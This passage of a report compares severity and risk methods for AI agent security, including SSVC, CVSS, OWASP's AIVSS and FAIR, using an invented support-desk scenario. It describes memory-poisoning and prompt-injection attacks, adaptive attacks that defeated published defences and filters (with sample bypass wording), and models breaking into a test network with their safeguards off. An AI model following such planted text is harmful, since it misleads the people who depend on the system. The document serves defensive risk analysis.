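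SSVC does no arithmetic. Its answers form ordinal scales, which have an order but no distances between values. "Active exploitation" ranks above "published method", but CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* points out that subtracting one from the other makes no sense. MAESTRO counts Critical as 4 and multiplies it by 0.5 if a defence is half finished, which gives 2, the equivalent of Medium. That calculation assumes that Critical is exactly twice Medium and that a half-finished defence removes half the risk.

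In SSVC, people choose the action for each row of the table. A cautious firm can assign Immediate where another assigns Scheduled, and the two can see exactly where they differ. CERT/CC found that people could raise questions especially easily by saying things like "I'm unsure about row 16". It also found that a table can grow too large. An early version had 225 rows for only four outcomes, so analysts collected details that didn't affect the decision.

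CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* argues that numbers are more useful when data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition. This is a good reason to avoid unsupported calculations, but analysts must still use judgement and can disagree about an answer. In CERT/CC's pilot test of agreement, SSVC's own authors rated just nine vulnerabilities, which is too narrow a test to show how well other people would agree.

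### The version for agents

SSVC was designed for software flaws, and its standard questions do not cover shared memory or an agent's authority. A contributor to the project, ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, proposed a version for agents in November 2025. It takes its name and factors from AIVSS, a numerical severity score for AI systems. There are twelve factors, including memory use and interactions between agents, and each has three values. A single table would need 3¹² = 531,441 rows, so the draft groups the factors into smaller tables.

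The proposal was still an unmerged draft in June 2026. Its main page, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, had a complete 27-row table but only a placeholder for an introduction. Each row combines evidence of exploitation, the system's "agentic impact level" and how far the damage could spread. Only one row leads to Defer, and 19 lead to Out-of-cycle or Immediate.

Under CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, the support desk would probably get the highest level, "prime mover", because its agents can change live software without approval and outside text can freely alter what they remember. The answer for exploitation is "public proof of concept", since researchers have published ways to poison agents' memories. With those two answers, the action is Immediate if an attack could threaten the firm's survival and Out-of-cycle otherwise.

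The draft therefore separates the four surfaces less than the tier ratings did. CERT/CC intends the agentic impact level for a whole system, so every surface gets the same level. If the firm believes that an attacker's code on its servers could put it out of business, the memory, task board and saved run state are all rated Immediate, even though an attack through saved run state is less likely. Customer email, where the worst credible harm is a serious data leak that the firm would survive, is rated Out-of-cycle.

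## The case for a numerical severity score

Under the SSVC draft, the support desk's memory, task board and saved run state could all get the rating Immediate, and a firm with time to fix only one would still have to choose among them. A severity score would give each weakness a number. Supporters argue that a fixed formula makes ratings repeatable, because anyone who gives the same answers about a weakness gets the same number. It also lets organisations compare results, because they all use the same questions and weights.

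Security teams also have procedures built around such scores. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) points out that teams already use CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, in work tickets, repair deadlines and rules about what they may release. Flaws in agent software now enter the same process. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) cites CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used Model Context Protocol software with a CVSS score of 9.6. It also reports that Claude Code had 22 published security advisories, that the workflow platform n8n had 57, and that one agent project released a new version every eight hours on average. Numerical scores help with this pace because a program can sort them, whereas no workshop could discuss changes that quickly.

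### Why Microsoft dropped DREAD

Microsoft engineers created DREAD while working to make Visual Studio, the company's programming tool, more secure. The name stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the version described in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DREAD Threat Modeling*, an analyst rates each from 0 to 10 and averages the five ratings to get a score out of ten.

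Adding DREAD's five ratings lets a high one make up for a low one. If the other three ratings are equal, a damaging attack that nobody can carry out (10 for damage, 0 for exploitability) gets the same total as an easy attack that does no harm (0 for damage, 10 for exploitability). David LeBlanc, one of DREAD's creators, wrote on Microsoft's website that the model was fairly reasonable and that its biggest problem was how the team calculated the overall score. According to eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?*, he also argued that the five components are not highly correlated. That is a good reason to record all five, but it also means a single total loses a lot of information.

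Microsoft later dropped DREAD, and the main complaint was that its ratings were inconsistent. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, wrote a post for the company titled "DREAD is DEAD, please stop". According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, nothing defines the difference between a 6 and a 7 for damage, so ratings vary, especially in the middle of the scale.

Undefined ratings cause more trouble when a team uses a cut-off. Shostack (2019), in the mailing-list discussion *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, describes a team that treats any score of 8 or more as critical. Someone suggests lowering discoverability from 7 to 6, which would bring the score just below 8, and the suggestion is hard to refuse without guidance on how a 6 differs from a 7. Shostack adds that a team with consistent DREAD scores must have supplied its own guidance, such as examples of a 3 and a 7. He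 is objecting to undefined ratings, and a scoring system could meet that objection by defining every answer.

### CVSS and harm that spreads

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) replaces DREAD's open-ended ratings with a few defined choices. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, four choices describe how easily someone could exploit a flaw:

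- attack vector (AV): whether the attacker can work over a network or needs to be closer to the machine
- attack complexity (AC): low, or high if success depends on special conditions
- privileges required (PR): none, an ordinary login or administrator rights
- user interaction (UI): whether a legitimate user has to do something, such as click a link

Each choice has a fixed weight. Low complexity counts as 0.77, for example, and high complexity as 0.44. The analyst also rates the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as None, Low or High, with High counting as 0.56. The calculation is

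exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact scores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The easiest attacks have an exploitability score of 3.89. If such an attack has a High impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability, its impact score is 3.60 and its base score is 7.5.

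These equations apply when the harm stays within the system that contains the flaw. For harm that spreads, version 3.1 has a single yes-or-no setting called Scope, which switches to different equations. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, instead has separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings for the "vulnerable system" and for "subsequent systems".

The separate ratings suit shared state. A false "known fix" might do little harm to the support desk's memory, which keeps working, but great harm to the live servers. OWASP recommends that analysts consider every system a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated work and messages to other agents.

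CVSS still does not measure how easily text can redirect an agent, or how much more harm agents can do by combining skills. Hossain and colleagues argue that a dangerous attack written entirely in ordinary language can therefore get a low score.

### AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to fill this gap. Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, introduced its first release, version 0.5, as the work of more than 100 experts who thought that scores designed for conventional software struggled with agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March 2026. Its formula is

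AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score. F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent system, each 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and M on how well the organisation has protected against it.

An agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw more severe. In OWASP's illustration, an SQL injection with a base score (B) of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The formula therefore uses B as the minimum score and adds part of the gap between B and 10, depending on the agent's abilities.

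The table applies the ten factors to the support desk, with invented ratings.

| Factor | What earns a full rating of 1 | Support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Agents change live or critical systems without a person's approval | 1 |
| Tools | Agents have broad, powerful tools, such as ones that deploy code | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tool use | 1 |
| Context | A wide range of signals from the surroundings drives decisions | 0.5 |
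| Non-determinism | Results vary a lot, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why an agent acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Agents can take on different roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Agents coordinate in complex ways | 1 |
| Self-modification | Agents can alter their tools or control flow, or write or run code | 1 |

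F is therefore 8. Suppose the false "known fix" has a CVSS base of 7.0. Researchers have published ways to poison memories, so T is 0.97, and the firm has no relevant protection, so M is 1. The score is 7 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.3, which makes the false fix Critical. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, with Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0 and Low below that.

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working method and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy, and because AI can quickly turn a published description into a working attack. An analyst without information about exploitation uses 0.97, which is a sensible default for prompt injection because the published example may be the attack.

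M is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. The default is 1, because protections for agents are often incomplete or untested. To use 0.67, an analyst has to show that the protection is in place, tested and consistently enforced.

### OWASP's examples and its survey

OWASP works through one scenario for each of ten risks. It also surveyed project contributors in December 2025 about which risks were most severe. The table compares the results.

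| Risk | CVSS base | AIVSS score | Position in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | Highest |
| Supply chain and dependencies | 9.3 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | Low |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 9.2 | Near the top |
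| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Near the top |

In the memory scenario, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the database that a company's public-relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. F is 7.5, so the score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.9, which is High. If attackers were already using the method, T would be 1 instead of 0.97 and the score would round to 9.0, which is Critical. OWASP considers that difference in T negligible, but here it changes the severity band.

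The scenario is a poor guide to scoring the support desk's memory because OWASP rates the harm to all subsequent systems as None. A false fix at the support desk could reach the live servers, and copying OWASP's ratings would leave out that harm, which matters most.

The survey gives the scores only limited support. Contributors ranked goal manipulation near the top, but OWASP's example of it has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures low, but the example for that category scores 9.4. These mismatches do not prove the formula wrong, because each score describes one scenario, while the survey asked about whole categories. The goal manipulation scenario is also mild, since the assistant only gives inaccurate answers.

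The contributors' average ratings covered only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as support for scoring the risks with many factors, because the risks seem closely connected. It could equally mean that contributors disagreed or could not tell which risks were worse. The survey is also not an independent test of the project, because the respondents worked on it.

### What the formula does to the numbers

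All ten of OWASP's examples end up High or Critical, although their CVSS bases covered all four bands. Rearranging the formula shows why. If *k* stands for F × T / 10, the score before mitigation is

(1 − *k*) × B + 10*k*

For the support desk, *k* is 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.776, so each extra point of CVSS base adds only 0.224 to the final score. A minor flaw with a base of 2.0 becomes 8.2, and a serious one with a base of 8.0 becomes 9.6, so a gap of 6 points shrinks to 1.4. Even a flaw with a base close to zero would score about 7.8, so without mitigation every flaw rated with these factors is High or Critical. Any with a base of 5.4 or more is Critical.

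When the agent's abilities account for most of the score, OWASP advises the organisation to restrict the agent, for example by limiting its tools or shortening its memory, instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. That is good advice for the support desk, where nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow text. But the advice applies to the whole system and does not help the firm decide which flaws to fix first.

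The analyst could spread the scores out by rating the factors separately for each flaw. OWASP does this in its examples, scoring Language 0 when a flaw is purely in the code, even if the agent takes instructions in ordinary language. But the written definitions describe the agent, not the flaw, so two careful analysts could choose different values of F. This weakens the claim that the formula makes ratings repeatable.

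Hossain and colleagues take a different approach and keep the agent's danger separate from the CVSS score. They rate agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that people share online, on five scales from 0 to 3:

SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) / 2.7

The scales cover how easily a user's text can redirect the skill (IFR), how sensitive its data is (DG), how hard its actions are to undo (AI), how far harm could spread (BR) and how much worse the skill becomes when combined with others (CA). A hypothetical skill that deletes emails on request gets 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, for a score of 7.2. Hossain and colleagues argue that combining the two scores would hide useful disagreements between them, such as when a skill looks harmless as code but dangerous as an agent. Keeping the scores separate avoids the compression in AIVSS but leaves the reader with two numbers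 to weigh.

They also report that using equal weights barely changes the score, from 6.65 to 6.59 for the average memory-poisoning skill. This is a weak test, because four of that skill's five ratings lie between 2.00 and 2.11, and changing the weights on nearly equal numbers has little effect on their average.

### Memory, mitigation and bands in AIVSS

Shared memory has little influence on an AIVSS score because the formula weights persistence as one of ten equal factors, even when an attack depends on it. With a CVSS base of 7, persistent memory and multi-agent interaction together add at most 3 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.58 points. If the support desk had neither, the false fix would score 8.7 (High) instead of 9.3 (Critical), even though the attack would be impossible without stored text that passes between agents.

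In OWASP's memory scenario, the subsequent-system ratings are None, so they do not raise B. In other cases, a defender of the formula could argue that these ratings already raise B when harm spreads between agents, but then the multi-agent factor would count some of that harm twice.

Strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7, which is Medium, because it multiplies a maximum score of 10 by 0.67. A firm that urgently fixes only High and Critical risks would never urgently fix a flaw that it had rated as strongly mitigated. OWASP says it would not let the mitigation multiplier, M, go below 0.67 because agents can behave in ways that tested protections fail to anticipate. It describes the value as provisional, agreed by the people who designed the scoring system, and open to change as organisations collect evidence. The unpredictability of agents is a reason to limit the credit for mitigation,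 but M also multiplies the ordinary technical part of the score, and OWASP doesn't explain why strong protection should always bring even the worst flaw down to Medium.

The score can depend on where an analyst records a control. Suppose the firm requires a person to approve every deployment. If the analyst records this as a reduction in autonomy from 1 to 0.5, the score for the false fix falls from 9.3 to 9.2 and stays Critical. If the analyst records it as strong mitigation, the score falls to 6.2, which is Medium.

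OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and should not be averaged. It advises users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses a severity boundary. This advice removes some false precision but makes the boundaries matter more, since users would treat 8.9 and 9.0 differently but 9.0 and 10.0 the same.

The warning also applies to the formula. F/10 is the average of ten ordinal ratings. Averaging them assumes that moving from no memory to session memory adds as much risk as moving from session memory to long-term memory, and that either step adds as much as a similar change in opacity. OWASP gives no evidence that these steps are equal, though it presents its scores as complementary to SSVC, which does not need that assumption.

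### Scores for whole attack paths

AIVSS scores one flaw at a time, but the support desk's worst outcomes require several steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, put CVSS ratings on an attack-defence tree, which is an attack tree with each defence attached to the step it makes harder. They chose CVSS over DREAD because security teams widely use it and public databases contain thousands of scored flaws. Their method uses version 3.1, in which most of those scores are available.

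The analyst first matches each step in the tree to a known software flaw that works in a similar way and copies its exploitability ratings. The method then combines the steps:

- Where the attacker has alternatives, it takes the maximum, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- Where the attacker needs every step, it takes the minimum, because the hardest step limits the attack.
- It adds impact once, at the attacker's goal, so that harm does not count again at every step.

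Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate this with a toy attack path. The attacker can prepare the attack in either of two ways, with exploitability 2.8 and 1.6, so preparation gets the higher figure, 2.8. Carrying out the attack has an exploitability of 2.1. The attacker needs both stages, so the path gets the lower of their two figures, 2.1. The attack does high harm to confidentiality only, which adds 3.6, for a score of 5.7.

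The approach improves on scoring surfaces separately because it shows which stage limits the attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi applied it to a model of a hospital assistant in which a language model works with patient records and outside tools. They considered three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them. Of the trees' 15 main branches, 13 scored 7.5.

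The scores cluster because most branches contained a low-complexity attack that anyone could carry out over a network without a login or a user's help, and each goal involved High harm to only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For such attacks, the exploitability and impact subscores always add up to 3.89 + 3.60, which rounds to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the scores become more useful when an analyst compares defences, and that the trees still show where each attack could be stopped. They also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 gives similar scores to different attacks on language models.

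Their comparison of defences against prompt injection shows both the value of the method and a problem with it.

| Defences | Path exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect one way of reaching the model's input | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Make the injection itself harder | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five ways and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

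Protecting one way in has a limited effect because the attacker can use another, which is useful to know before spending money. But once the firm has protected all five ways in, human approval does not improve the score, because preparation is already at least as hard as the injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid paying twice, although they still recommend approval as a safeguard. However, approval could stop an attacker who gets past the first defences, and the minimum rule does not count this benefit.

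For the same reason, the length of a path has no effect on its score. An attack with six steps, each with an exploitability of 2.1, scores the same as an attack with one such step. At the support desk, the false fix could fail at any step it has to pass, but the score reflects only the hardest one.

A less obvious flaw is that the method's score can fall when an attacker gains another way to prepare. Before combining the two stages, the method replaces the second stage's attack complexity with the complexity of most of the ways to prepare for it. It treats a tie as High, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, but High complexity lowers the score. Suppose an attacker has one easy way to prepare and the path scores 7.5. If the analyst discovers another, more complex way, the tie makes the second stage High complexity and the score falls to 5.9.

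Some defences cannot change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi recognise that monitoring and logging reduce the overall harm, but leave them out of the calculation because these measures help a firm respond to an attack without making the attack harder to carry out. Giving the support desk a monitor, or a way to trace stored text to its source, would therefore leave its scores unchanged.

The scores also leave out harm to other systems. Nagaraja and Bahsi fix the Scope setting at "unchanged" because all three of their goals lie within the hospital assistant. Setting it to "changed" would raise the CVSS 3.1 score of a typical path in their results from 7.5 to 8.6. An analyst assessing the support desk would need the "changed" setting, or the subsequent-system ratings in CVSS 4.0, to count harm to the live servers.

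## The case for estimating probabilities and losses

The false "known fix" has an AIVSS score of 9.3, which is Critical, but the support desk's owners cannot compare that score with the cost of paying someone to approve every new software package. People who favour estimating probabilities and losses would express both the risk and the cost of approval in money. They argue that analysts already have beliefs about how often an attack will succeed and what it will cost, whatever scale they use to report them. If analysts write those beliefs as ranges of numbers, colleagues can combine them with other estimates, check them against what happens and correct them.

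Douglas Hubbard, author of the *How to Measure Anything* books, is one of the best-known advocates of estimating probabilities and losses. Krisper (2021) draws on his work in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, which lists 24 problems with tiers and the scores behind them. One is that a tier does not show how unsure the analyst was. Krisper recommends that the analyst estimate a plausible range for each factor, simulate many combinations of values, and compare the simulated losses with what the organisation is willing to lose.

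Talbot defended risk matrices partly because discussing a risk can be more useful than the rating itself. Hubbard, by Krisper's account, thinks a discussion can leave people satisfied without improving their decisions, so someone has to measure how well a method performs. Numerical estimates make this possible, but it can be slow because risks can take years to materialise. Krisper, whose research group is developing a numerical tool, acknowledges this delay and accepts that a numerical analysis can also leave out an important factor.

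### How FAIR breaks down a risk

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) divides a risk into parts that are easier to estimate. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, a standard from an industry consortium, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable size of future loss. The frequency side is

loss events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

FAIR calls the number of attempts "threat event frequency" and the chance of success "vulnerability", so a vulnerability here is a probability, not a flaw in software. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the system and how likely they are to act when they do. Whether they act depends on what they expect to gain, how much effort they expect to need and how likely they are to get caught. At the support desk, an attempt takes one email and carries little risk, so the main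 deterrent is probably how little attackers could gain from a small booking company.

An analyst can estimate the chance that an attack succeeds from past attempts or by comparing attackers with the defence. For the comparison, the analyst ranks attackers by skill and resources and judges what share of them the defence would stop. If it would stop the weakest 80%, and the firm's attackers are typical of those ranked, an attack has a 20% chance of success.

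On the loss side, FAIR lists six forms.

| Form of loss | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|
| Productivity | Bookings the firm cannot take while the service is down |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers and staff overtime |
| Replacement | Rebuilding the servers |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties and settlements over leaked data |
| Competitive advantage | A rival learns the firm's plans |
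| Reputation | Customers leave or never sign up |

Some of these costs follow directly from the attack. Others arise only if customers, regulators or the press react, so the analyst estimates the chance of a reaction separately from its cost. The Open Group notes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. It objects to citing the worst case without saying how likely it is.

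### Calibrated ranges

An analyst is calibrated if, over many estimates, their 90% ranges contain the true value nine times out of ten. Van Haren's pocket guide *The Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge* lists four exercises for becoming calibrated: starting with the absurd, breaking the problem into parts, testing one's confidence with a wheel, and challenging one's assumptions.

To estimate attempts per year, an analyst might start with a range of zero to a million and narrow it until narrowing it further feels risky. The analyst can then test the range by imagining a choice between two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the true value falls within the range, and the second wins if a spin of a wheel pays out, which happens 90% of the time. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range, so the range is too narrow. The original range of zero to a million is accurate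 but too wide to be useful, which is why The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) emphasises usefully precise estimates.

Analysts can start with published incident counts. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026. The NCSC gave support in 337 of those cases, 80 of which were nationally significant. These figures help estimate how often a reported attack is serious, but they can't establish a small firm's yearly chance of an attack, because nobody knows how many firms would have reported one.

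The Open Group calls an estimate accurate if the actual result falls within its range. That test works for a loss, but one year without an attack is not enough to tell whether a 10% probability was right. An analyst would have to collect many 10% estimates and check whether about a tenth of the events happened. A firm with one support desk will not have that many estimates, so its analyst would need to practise on other questions whose answers are known.

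### The false fix in dollars

The scenario is the false "known fix" from the tier ratings, with the same outside attacker and twelve-month period. All the inputs are invented.

| Input | 90% range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that attempt this attack per year | 2 to 50 | 10 |
| Chance that one email succeeds | 0.2% to 5% | 1% |
| Cost of one successful attack | $20,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 |

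A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value from each of the first two ranges, uses them to generate the number of successful attacks in one simulated year, and draws a cost for each attack. It repeats this thousands of times. The analyst must also choose a distribution, which sets how likely the values inside and outside each range are. In The Open Group's *O-RA Standard*, this choice replaces an older setting for confidence in the most likely value.

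The results below assume that the three inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values. An analyst can calculate the results directly from inputs this simple.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year, 90% range | 0.01 to 0.97 |
| Chance of at least one in the year | 17% |
| Chance of at least one that costs over $100,000 | 10% |
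| Chance of at least one that costs over $500,000 | 1.3% |
| Average loss per year | $42,000 |

An analyst who multiplied the three middle values would estimate a loss of $10,000 a year, a quarter of the expected loss. The expected loss is higher because it includes the rare years in which several inputs are bad at once.

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance that losses will exceed each amount. The owners can draw a second curve showing the chances they would tolerate. If they would accept at most a 5% chance of an attack that costs over $100,000, the current 10% is too high.

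Suppose that having a person approve every new package costs $5,000 a year and stops 90% of attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of an attack costing over $100,000 falls to 1.3%, and the average yearly loss falls by about $37,800. The estimated rate of successful attacks is vague, ranging from about one a century to one a year, but it can still support a decision. Approval saves more than it costs if the firm would otherwise suffer more than one successful attack every 29 years, which has a 78% probability under these inputs.

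### Attackers who respond to the defence

Those savings depend on attackers not changing their methods. An attacker who learns about the approval step could write a false fix that gets the coding agent to put the harmful lines into the firm's own code, so there would be no new package to approve.

Tony Cox, whose criticism of risk matrices Talbot discusses, made this kind of objection to numerical methods as well. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula behind methods for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage, which is essentially FAIR's calculation. Cox argued that the probability of an attack depends partly on the defence, because intelligent attackers adapt. He concluded that a defender should work out the attacker's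 best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

He also objected that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its factors. The Open Group's standard has the same weakness, since it assumes the factors are independent. Suppose the support desk is equally likely to face a weak or a strong attacker next year (the numbers are again invented).

| Attacker | Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Cost of a success | Expected loss |
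|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $80 |
| Strong | 18 | 1.8% | $180,000 | $58,320 |
| Average | 10 | 1% | $100,000 | $29,200 |

Multiplying the averages of the three factors gives $10,000, about a third of the true expected loss. A different risk with an expected loss of $20,000 would wrongly rank above this one. Brown and Cox (2011) stress in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that correlations can reverse the formula's rankings in this way.

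An attacker may also use the defender's analysis. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail, and so chooses the middle one. As a result, the attacks ranked most likely never happen, whatever ranking the experts produce.

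Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can do research. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 of them by defending only the target that is attacked, or 800,000 by covering both. If the attacker has the same information as the defender, the attacker will choose B, and defending only B saves the most lives. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, defending only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while covering both saves 576,000.

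Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox give these invented figures.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, but a defender who sees only the last row would protect against A, which looks worse only because skilled attackers have mostly chosen it. The support desk's owners could make the same mistake when reading their logs if skilled attackers had so far preferred email to planted web pages.

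Ezell, a defender of the formula, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have. They also cite Philip Tetlock's research, which they say found that experts' forecasts of what other nations, combatants and political leaders would do were slightly less useful than random guesses.

This evidence counts most against estimates of whether anyone will attack. The firm can more easily study the chance that an attempt succeeds, because it can test attacks on its own system. If it emailed its support desk 300 harmless false fixes and none reached the code, it could be 95% confident that emails of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time.

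### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Even a 1% success rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 500 | 99% |

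An analyst using FAIR therefore has to count attempts and successes in the same unit. If each email has a 1% chance of success, ten emails a year are a modest risk, but with ten campaigns of 500 emails each, almost every campaign would succeed at least once. An analyst who counted each campaign as one attempt but kept the 1% would understate the risk about a hundredfold.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the coding agent rejects a false fix because of its wording, it may also reject 500 copies of it, in which case the formula would overstate the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

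### Defences tested by attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) hold up when attackers adapt. For most of the defences, the originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero, usually from tests with a fixed list of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead had programs propose an attack, score the result, and revise the attack repeatedly. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

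The table gives three of the results for prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

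Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as the result of planted text. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% when the attacker did. The informed attacker added a line telling the model to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising a file.

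Filters that look for suspicious text did little better. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful attack was a note saying that company policy required staff to delete a tracking file whenever they rescheduled a meeting. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 human entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

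The 96% figure is closer to the chance that a long campaign succeeds than to the chance that a single email does, so it would be a mistake to use it in FAIR as the probability for a single email. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Against the filters, the attacking program also saw the filter's confidence score after each try, while someone emailing the support desk would see only the intake agent's replies. The tests differed between defences, so the rates do not show which defence is best. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

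Researchers have continued to automate such attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a technique for automatically producing jailbreaks that work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems. The support desk could therefore infer little from 300 failed emails in its own test about the chances of a new email whose sender had studied those failures.

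### How quickly attacks get cheaper

AISI also measures how well AI models can break into computer networks. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

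On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved a cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

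Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. One of Windows' built-in password protections was also off for technical reasons. A setup error let the models reach internal services without having to break in first, although they still had no login. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

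GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test, so the change between models is more informative than the success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller improvement on a different set of tests. Success on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any of the hardest ones.

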